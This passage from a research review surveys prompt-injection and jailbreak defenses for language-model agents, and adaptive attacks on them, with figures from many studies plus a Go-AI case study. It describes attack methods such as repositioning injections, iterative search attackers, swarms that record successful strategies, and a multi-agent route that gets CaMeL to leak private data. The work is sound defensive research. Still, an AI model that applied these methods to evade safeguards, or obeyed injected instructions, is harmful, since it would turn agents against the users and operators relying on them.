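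The evidence is weaker for the hypothesis that a defended model does worse on subjects missing from its defense training. It comes only from the three exams, without a comparison set of familiar subjects. On Llama 3, average accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. On Mistral, it fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign.

Li and colleagues describe these as results for single questions, but three of the four defended averages match the averages in the joined-question test to within rounding. The apparent topic effect may therefore be largely the position effect again. Accuracy on the first question of each pair is a better guide, since position should do little harm there. On MMLU, Llama 3's first-question accuracy fell from 68% to 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign, and Mistral's fell from about 46% to 30% with StruQ and 31% with SecAlign.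 The defenses reduced performance beyond the position effect, but unfamiliar topics are only one possible reason.

### Moving the injections during training

*Meta-SecAlign* comes closer to isolating the effect of position, because Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in where the injections appeared in the data. For one version, they put every injection at the end. For the other, they put 45% at the end and 45% at the beginning, and the remaining 10% were fake-answer attacks, which have to come at the end.

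The change raised the share of completed AgentDojo tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. It also raised accuracy on GPQA from 38.9% to 48.0% and the share of completed web-browsing tasks from 48.6% to 59.5%, close to the undefended model's 50.0% and 62.2%. Both versions were trained on the same answers, so a habit of giving one answer can't explain the difference.

On AgentDojo, the undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks, so the shortcut lowered completion by about 44 percentage points compared with having no defense. The defended model did better than the undefended one partly because it stopped getting stuck in loops of tool calls, and Chen and colleagues saw no such gain in other models. Varying the position alone was not enough. When they varied it but took the training answers from an older model, the trained model again completed 15.5% of the tasks.

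Training with injections at both ends could teach a model to recognize untrusted data, or just to distrust two places instead of one. Chen and colleagues tested injections in the middle, where they had placed none during training. They used 11,000 news articles, each with two to ten requests to print a certain word blended into the text. The undefended model complied in 52.9% of cases and the defended one in none. They also asked both models to rewrite sentences that were themselves instructions. The defended model did this correctly 78.9% of the time and the undefended one 19.8%, often because it carried out the instruction instead. A model that merely ignored suspicious places would have had trouble with this task.

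The change leaves one simple cue in place, because the user's instruction still comes before the injected one in every training example. A model could therefore succeed by obeying the first instruction and ignoring later ones. The AgentDojo results suggest that the model did not learn this rule, since it carried out the user's request even though the developer's general instructions came first.

Meta-SecAlign's protection still depends on which part of the prompt contains the attack. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested its method on four smaller models. It stopped 85.9% of injections in the data part but only 51.0% of those in the user's part. This is partly by design, since Meta-SecAlign assumes that the user is honest. But an honest user may still put an attack in the user's part by pasting a stranger's email into a request. When Chang and colleagues trained models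 on injections in both parts and taught them to examine each instruction before answering, the models stopped more than 91% of injections in each part. Training on both parts extends the defense to more of the prompt, but the reasoning step also accounts for much of the improvement.

Training examples can share regularities besides position. In Meta-SecAlign's examples, an injected instruction usually leads to an answer unrelated to the right one, such as "98" when the right answer is "True". In *LocalAlign*, Gong, Wang and Liu (2026) tried attacks that aim for a plausible wrong answer instead, such as recommending a different product. On a set of questions about research papers, hand-written attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, and 7.0% of the time after training on injections with plausible wrong answers.

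Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained Llama 3 to treat a developer's text as instructions and a user's text as data, using no attacks in training. When they swapped the two texts, the model's output hardly changed, because it had learned to obey certain kinds of task regardless of whose text contained them. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model resisted 96% of one set of attacks, up from 33%.

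Wang and colleagues then found another shortcut, in which the model gave special weight to whatever was closest to the start of the prompt. Putting a few general sentences before the developer's main instruction cut the model's accuracy on one test from 100% to below 50%. Blank text had a similar effect, and so did changing only the numbers that mark each word's position. More varied examples reduced this problem too, but the researchers warn of "an endless cycle of discovering and patching shortcuts".

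As an alternative, they made the intended cue easier to learn. They left a large gap in the position numbers between the developer's text and the user's, so that the boundary stood out wherever it fell. Without any swapped examples, this raised resistance to the same attacks from 33% to 62%. The gap helped less than the swapped examples on that test, but it did not require the researchers to know about the shortcut in advance.

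### Moving the injections during an attack

Refusing a harmless second question hurts users, but it doesn't show that an attacker would gain by moving an injection. Chen and colleagues tested this question more directly for StruQ and SecAlign, using about 9,100 prompts, each with a different injected task. They placed the injection at the start, middle or end of the data and measured how often Llama 3 followed it.

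| Defense | Success at start | Success in middle | Success at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 39.5% | 64.0% |
| StruQ | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| SecAlign | 11.0% | 3.6% | 6.5% |

Moving the attack from the end to the start raises its success rate against SecAlign from 6.5% to 11.0%, but lowers it against the undefended model. SecAlign has therefore made the start the best position, as the game-theory model predicts, but the gain is only 4.5 percentage points and the attack still succeeds far less often than it does against the undefended model. Attacks succeed even less often against StruQ, partly because the model had become worse at answering anything. A judge preferred its answers to the undefended model's only 18.9% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality.

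SecAlign's protection thus extends well beyond the end of the prompt, where its training examples place the injection. But even an injection at the start of the data comes after the user's instruction, so a model that ignored every instruction except the first would also do well at all three positions. The test therefore does not establish that the model can tell instructions from data.

Separate detectors seem to depend more on position. Chen and colleagues trained detectors on documents with planted instructions. For some of them, they put the instruction only at the start, only in the middle or only at the end. Each of these detectors worked well at the position it was trained on and much less well elsewhere, although those trained on the middle worked best at other positions.

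None of these position tests was adaptive, so the results show how much an attacker could gain by changing where the attack appears, but not how often attackers would discover or use this weakness. Attackers can also vary more than position, and Meta-SecAlign still fails against some attackers who tailor their text to the defended model.

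## Experiments on fixed defenses by attackers who know them

Several years before chatbots became common, researchers working on image classifiers discovered how misleading fixed tests can be. They were trying to defend against *adversarial examples*, images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten methods they tested for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who knew exactly how it worked got past it every time, and had to alter the images only about 10% more than without a detector. But even against an attacker unaware of them, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, so some of the original tests had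 been too weak.

Most attacks on classifiers use the *gradient*, which measures how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless or hard to calculate. Images that fooled the classifiers still existed, and the researchers found them by other means, such as approximating the gradient. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They could not refute the claims for a form of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, which creates new attacks on the model throughout training instead of using a stored collection. A model trained this way still classified 47% of small photographs correctly under attack.

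By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive test, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all 13 that they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Designers had often fitted their tests to past defenses, reusing an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. No single attack strategy would have worked on all 13. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up under adaptive tests, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and scales poorly to larger models.

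### Twelve defenses for language models

When researchers turned to jailbreaks and prompt injections, many went back to fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues chose their 12 defenses to cover four approaches:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimized to resist earlier jailbreaks.
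- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that look for attacks.
- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats the input as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the document and not from the user.

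At least seven of the 12 are fitted defenses.

All of the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, selects the most promising attempts, and updates the way it produces new ones. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, each with different access to the target:

- **Gradient attacks** need the model's internal calculations. The researchers used them only on RPO.
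- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. For each target, the attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts. It could read the methods section of the paper on the defense, and its score depended partly on how likely the target was to produce the desired words.
- **Search** uses a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries. It saw the target's output and a grade from another model. Against filters, it also saw the filter's verdict and confidence score.
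- **People** typed attacks into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. Nobody told them whether a defense was present.

The table shows the share of 80 AgentDojo scenarios in which an attack succeeded, first with one of the benchmark's fixed attacks and then with search. Meta-SecAlign is itself a model, so the researchers could add other defenses to it.

| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Meta-SecAlign, fixed | Meta-SecAlign, search |
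|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 5% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 4% | 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 6% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 0% | 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 4% | 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 4% | 82% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 0% | 84% |

Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo here, compared with the 2% its developers had reported. On other benchmarks, attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and every case tried against StruQ. They also made a model protected by Data Sentinel do the attacker's task instead of the user's. The model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

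Some of the contrasts between fixed attacks and search exaggerate how much the defense did against fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while search succeeded over 95% of the time. But the 1% for Spotlighting in the table comes from adding it to Meta-SecAlign, which already resisted most fixed attacks. On Gemini, Spotlighting only lowered the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 28%. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a score of zero there is no evidence that the defense works.

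PIGuard and MELON are the clearest examples of defenses that looked good and then failed, since both completely stopped the fixed attack on Gemini. PIGuard resisted search better than any other defense on that model, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would resist search even this well if developers tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate.

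### What attackers gain from knowing a defense

MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about its second run. On the Llama 3.3 model, the fixed attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and search without knowledge of MELON succeeded in 76%. With full details of MELON, the search soon found a way to make the agent behave differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%. Most of the increase from 23% to 95% therefore required no knowledge of MELON.

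The uninformed attacker could still see how the defended agent responded to each attempt. That feedback, together with the freedom to revise, raised the success rate by 53 percentage points over the fixed attack, and knowledge of the design added another 19. So keeping a design secret will do little if attackers can practice on the product.

Later work also suggests that practice on the target matters more than general knowledge. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker made of 16 cooperating agents that share notes. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make a model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios. This figure barely changed, to 34%, when the attacker was given a record of strategies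 that had worked on an older Gemini model. It fell to 5% when the attacker could record its successes during the test and reuse them in later scenarios.

A less capable attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash itself, gained more from the ready-made record, which cut resistance from 91% to 73%. Shared jailbreaks may help less skilled people in the same way.

Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that beat the prompting defenses and those that worked without the defenses. Many of these attacks presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. More generally, the researchers noticed no search strategy that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet.

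In the chatbot example, attackers had to leave role-play for another route before the average success rate rose. Here, rewording an attack within the same route was enough, and it took few queries. In scenarios where search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was 13 with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker would have little reason to learn a new method, so a defender's logs would show variations on the same kind of attack rather than a switch to another kind.

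### What the human contest measured

The contest's 500-odd entrants competed for $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues could compare people with automated search in 29 scenarios, each pairing a defense with a model. At least one person's attack succeeded in every scenario, while automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

The 100% figure reflects the best results of a large group. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. One succeeded in 75% of them, slightly better than search, and the other two did worse. Search was also run only once per scenario in this comparison. Its results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have done better.

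Success per submission was much lower. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. At those rates, an attacker would need about nine attempts per success without MELON and 250 with it. Needing 250 might well discourage someone who planned only a few attempts.

These rates are hard to trust. In another scenario, PromptGuard appeared to raise the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.3% to 23.8%, even though a filter that only blocks text should not make attacks easier. Differences in who entered and how often they resubmitted probably explain much of the gap. The contest rewarded the shortest successful text, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variants.

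### Weaker and stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues arguably gave their attackers too many advantages. They assumed attackers had plenty of computing power, chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense, and gave the search attack access to the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker would rarely see. They also used different benchmarks for different defenses, mostly following the original papers. For example, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase in the StruQ test, but had to make the agent take a harmful action on AgentDojo.

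Nasr and colleagues agree that readers shouldn't use the results to rank the defenses. On computing power, they reply that nobody should call a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day. Their attacks also usually needed far fewer than 800 queries, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. The human entrants didn't have confidence scores and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters.

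Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, better show how much protection remains against an attacker with a small budget. They turned three existing agent tests into prompt injection tests and allowed 12 rounds of revision per attack. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and computer apps, attacks on an undefended DeepSeek model achieved 50.0% of the attacker's goals. The rate fell to 20.8% with Prompt Sandwiching, 25.0% with Spotlighting and 35.4% with MELON.

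Prompt Sandwiching thus more than halved attackers' success rate against 12 rounds of revision, and Spotlighting halved it, although both had hardly slowed the 800-query search on Gemini. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a defense's value clearly depends on how long attackers persist. The benefit also varied by task. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, Spotlighting reduced attackers' success rate only from 44.4% to 37.8%.

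Other repeat tests had similar results. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attacks on a small Qwen model succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across defenses, while the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign had seemed among the best defenses against fixed attacks, but they let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight injection defenses they tested in 2025, with success rates above 50%.

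Some defenses still block most attempts after attackers adapt to them. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a defense that rechecks a request using a caption of an accompanying image. The defense cut one jailbreak's success rate from 78% to 6%, and the best adaptive attack raised it only to 24%. Combining the two adaptive attacks tested lowered the rate to 2%, because the pushier wording made the model refuse. The test used only 50 prompts and one model.

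Models themselves have also become much harder to attack. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, human-written attacks from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes making GPT-5.6 more resistant by training it against an attacker that kept improving.

Against the swarm of agents, however, the result depended heavily on which model was attacking. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario when the attackers were older Gemini models. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in 87% of scenarios, and in 66% when the attacker could use all 320 attempts. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights are public, each resisted in 1%.

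The tests ran without Google's additional protections outside the model, so these success rates don't apply to its products. The attacker's goals were also harmless, and a model might refuse dangerous actions. Even so, a developer who tests a model against today's attackers may overestimate how well it will resist next year's.

### Restricting what an agent can do

All of the defenses described so far try either to make a model ignore an attack or to detect one. Developers can instead assume that some attacks will fool the model, and limit what it can do afterward. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. Each is meant to prevent untrusted text that an agent has read from triggering a harmful action.

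Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to the user's boss. In a *plan-then-execute* design, the agent decides before opening the calendar that it will read today's entries and then send one email to the boss. An attacker who has planted instructions in a calendar entry can't add an action or change the recipient, however persuasive the instructions are, but can still change the email's contents.

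*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every action against a policy.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their search experiments because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, so their results don't apply to every kind of defense. They also say that these designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which presents another automated attack, excludes the same designs and also criticizes them as inflexible.

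How much a defense reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, partly because the attack text was difficult to deliver to CaMeL. But it completed none of the Terminal-Bench tasks and only 33.7% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, compared with 82.5% without a defense.

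Many useful tasks require an agent to read something before it can decide what to do. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that should add an event to a calendar only if an email is a meeting request. The agent can ask the user to approve each such action, but users who are asked often may start approving actions without checking them.

Progent is less restrictive. It lets the agent choose its actions as it goes but checks each one against a set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small Qwen model on part of AgentDojo. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

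They then designed an attack to persuade the language model that writes Progent's rules to permit the harmful action. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, probably because the gentler wording was also less likely to persuade the agent. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools of this kind, call this a single weak attack on a weak model. They did not test an attacker who tries to do harm using only actions the rules already allow.

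Rules also have to suit the task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that its system, FIDES, stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it had appropriate policies, but let some through when the researchers turned the policy checks off.

A restriction can be very simple when the developer knows exactly what to prevent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets in its instructions, using an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This approach is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because the harm comes from the answer itself, which can take many forms.

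Restrictions of this kind come closer to a minimax defense than filters do, because they block an action however the attack is worded. An attacker has to find a route that the designer left open. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes one such route in systems where several agents work together. CaMeL treats text from a database as untrusted in the agent that first reads it. But when that agent's output reaches another agent as part of a request, the second agent's planning model may treat the attacker's words as trusted instructions and send private information to the attacker.

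## Experiments in which defense and attack take turns

In most of the tests above, the attacker adapted while the defense stayed the same. In practice, a developer who discovers a successful attack usually changes the defense, and the attacker can then adapt to the change. Researchers have followed one such exchange through many turns in the board game Go.

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and searches through possible continuations before it moves. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions considered for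 each move. More visits make the program stronger but slower. According to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a version from December 2023 needs only 64 visits to exceed the highest rating any human has reached.

Go should favor the defender, because attackers can only make legal moves and a program can, in principle, learn to beat them without playing worse against ordinary opponents. By contrast, a chatbot that refuses more attacks usually also refuses more harmless requests.

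### The first patch

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained neural networks to beat KataGo. Each attacker practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player couldn't score a territory that still had a few stray enemy stones in it. KataGo passed without removing them. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, though its training used only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. When KataGo searched with eight visits, the attacker won only 15% of games, unless it used a search of its own that took much more computing power.

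The researchers patched this weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. No attacker won that way again, but a new attacker they trained against the patched program found a far more serious weakness.

In this *cyclic attack*, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late, and loses the whole ring at once. The attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits and 72% against the unpatched program at ten million visits. It otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. Amateurs can stop the attack by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

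The cyclic attack also works on the unpatched program, so the patch did not create this weakness. The first attacker had found an easier way to win. Once the patch blocked it, further training led to an attack that works even when KataGo searches deeply.

### Training against the cyclic attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from hand-written positions that showed the cyclic attack. Go players online found other versions of the attack, and the developer added positions showing those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker eventually stopped winning.

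Researchers then trained new attackers against the updated program. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues. The last column compares the total computing power used to train the attacker with the total used to train KataGo.

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
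| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | First retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

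At 4,096 visits, the cyclic attackers' win rate fell from 97% to 47% after the first months of defensive training, then rose to 65% and later 75%. Each figure also depends on how well the attacker's training went, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that KataGo was becoming easier to attack. The third retrained attacker, for example, was still improving when the researchers stopped training it. But these results don't suggest that attackers were running out of variants of the cyclic attack.

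The "gift" attack works differently, by exploiting Go's rule against recreating an earlier board position. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently to capture one back. The rule blocks the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives a signal marking the moves this rule forbids. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

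Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early copy of the original attacker, made before it learned the cyclic attack. The three retrained cyclic attackers all started from networks that already used the cyclic attack. Attackers seem to keep using the kind of attack they started with, so a tester who always starts from the last successful attack may miss other kinds. KataGo's developer later checked older versions of the program and found that they misjudged the gift positions too.

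In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attacker and the second retrained cyclic attacker to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The third retrained attacker then beat the May version by making KataGo build a larger, longer ring.

Retraining an attacker took much less compute than the shares in the table, because those include the training of the older attackers that each new one started from. The third retrained attacker needed 293 additional GPU-days (days of work on one V100, an older Nvidia chip), less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the KataGo version it beat. Once some of the attacks had been discovered, a human expert was able to reproduce them without a computer.

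### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developer had devoted only a tiny share of training to attacks. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a defender could cover every possible attack by training on many more of them. They started with the undefended 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, and ran nine rounds.

In each round, the defender trained first, playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving. The researchers then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it. They started with a defender that used very few visits, and gave it more each time the attacker won often enough. Min-max training has a similar aim, but here the defender faced one new attacker at a time. Games from earlier rounds stayed in the defender's training data, which probably helped it remember how to beat the old attackers.

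In every round, the defender soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on. The final defender beat all nine attackers it had trained against (the original and those from the first eight rounds). The round-nine attacker, which trained after the defender's last turn, still won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that attacker took 26% as much computing power as training the defender, with the training of earlier attackers included in both totals.

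The researchers also trained two new attackers without using the intermediate defenders. One started from the early copy that had led to the gift attack. It won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, though its training took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The other started from the original cyclic attacker and won 91% at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the two attackers won only 4% and 5% of games, respectively.

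The attackers from all nine rounds and the two fresh attackers used the cyclic attack. They differed in details such as the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. One attacker kept the inner group tiny, and another built a very large one. Human players who know how to beat one version can beat them all. KataGo seems to have learned to recognize particular kinds of ring instead of the general danger. Language models that learned to ignore instructions at the end of a prompt had a similar problem.

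The weakness might have come from the type of neural network. KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighborhoods, and KataGo's developer suggested that it might have learned a local test of whether a group is safe, which fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. This program lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to a cyclic attacker retrained against it. The original cyclic attacker, which had not been trained against this program, also won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly.

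### What the defenses achieved

The defended programs were still harder to beat than the original, especially when they searched deeply. At 65,536 visits, the most successful attackers won 42% of games against the nine-round defender and 56% against KataGo's May 2024 version. The undefended program lost 72% of its games with ten million visits, more than 150 times as much search. Since extra search helps the defender, the difference at equal search is probably larger.

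Nine rounds of training on past attacks helped KataGo much less at low visits. After about 500 GPU-days of training, the first fresh attacker won over 60% of games at 256 visits. The original attacker had needed longer to threaten undefended KataGo. Training on past attacks may have helped KataGo detect the danger when it could search further ahead, without greatly improving its evaluation of a position before search.

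Defensive training may also have left attackers with fewer options. The second retrained attacker built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect it did so because other shapes no longer worked reliably. An attacker with few working variants is easier to patch against, and this one's win rate fell faster after the developer's update than the original attacker's had.

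The nine-round defender lost some ordinary playing strength through its training. The undefended version beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, though the defender was still far stronger than any human.

Over nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days, while the attacker's turns took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Most of the computation in this kind of defense therefore goes to finding new attacks to train on. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find them with less computation, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning how to beat it. Companies with a public chatbot have an advantage because people who attack it supply new examples that the company doesn't have to find itself.

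### Language-model defenses that update themselves

The 2024 rapid-response experiment by Peng and colleagues was an early test of learning from examples of past attacks. The experiment ended after the defender's turn. All the unseen variants came from the same six jailbreak methods the filter had learned from, so the experiment didn't test how the filter would handle a different method.

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, made such updates automatic. After each task, the same language model, in a separate call, reads the whole record and judges whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, the system writes up to three general rules that describe when a similar attack may be under way and how to respond. It groups related rules under a broader one. When the next request arrives, it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions. The model doesn't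 change, and new rules can help only with later tasks.

The researchers tested the defense with AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, two programs that revise their jailbreaks after seeing the target's replies. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each program eventually succeeded. It compares the new defense with the best of four other defenses that did not update.

| Target model | Attack | No defense | Best fixed defense | Self-Evolving Defense |
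|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The improvement was large on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the easiest of the three models to jailbreak with either program. On Kimi K3, the best fixed defense did nearly as well.

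Turning attacks into general rules accounted for part of the gain. When the system showed DeepSeek-V4-Flash only the records of earlier successful attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 98.0% to 42.3%. Writing rules from those records lowered it to 28.1%, and grouping the rules under broader ones lowered it to 17.8%. KataGo had no comparable step, because it trained on games and positions without any description of what they had in common.

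The attackers got further turns after each update, because they kept revising their prompts against the defense's current rules. In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without a defense, typically after three rounds of revision, and on 10 with the defense, typically after 11 or 12. But the attackers could not read the rules, and nobody designed a new attack around how the system chooses them. Analyzing the remaining failures, Le and colleagues note that the system often finds no relevant rule when an attack takes an unfamiliar form.

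Another experiment tested how much the continual updating mattered. X-Teaming attacked GLM-5.2 with a long series of requests, and the researchers froze the rules of one version of the defense after the first 100. Over the whole series, the attack succeeded 23.4% of the time without a defense, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% with continued updates. The frozen rules provided most of the protection, even though the attacker could keep probing them. If the totals include the first 100 requests, when both versions were still learning, they understate the benefit of later updates.

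Le and colleagues did not hold out any attack families to test the rules on. The defense started each benchmark with an empty memory, and each adaptive test used a single attack program, so the defense always learned from the kind of attack it would face next. They warn that the defense may be less effective against attacks that differ substantially from past ones.

Automatic updates can also make the defense block legitimate work. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a test of how agents respond to misuse, the average score fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. Some of these tasks involved steps that looked suspicious on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labeled them harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

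### A third turn in CAITLYN

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects agents from prompt injections in the files, search results and web pages they read. The system starts with 24 defensive tools based on published research, some of which are simple scripts and others instructions for a language model. When an attack gets through, a language model writes new detection rules. The system accepts a rule only if the rule catches every example of the attack that prompted it and flags no more than one of five harmless texts. A further check removes rules that are too broad.

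The researchers built a test of 200 attacks from nine families that the original tools did not cover. In one attack, a file listed a genuine security contact and then gave the attacker's address in a later status field. The original tools provided almost no protection. Between 77.0% and 79.5% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent, and the rates were much the same with no defense. This is the closest any of these three studies of self-updating defenses comes to a result on unseen families.

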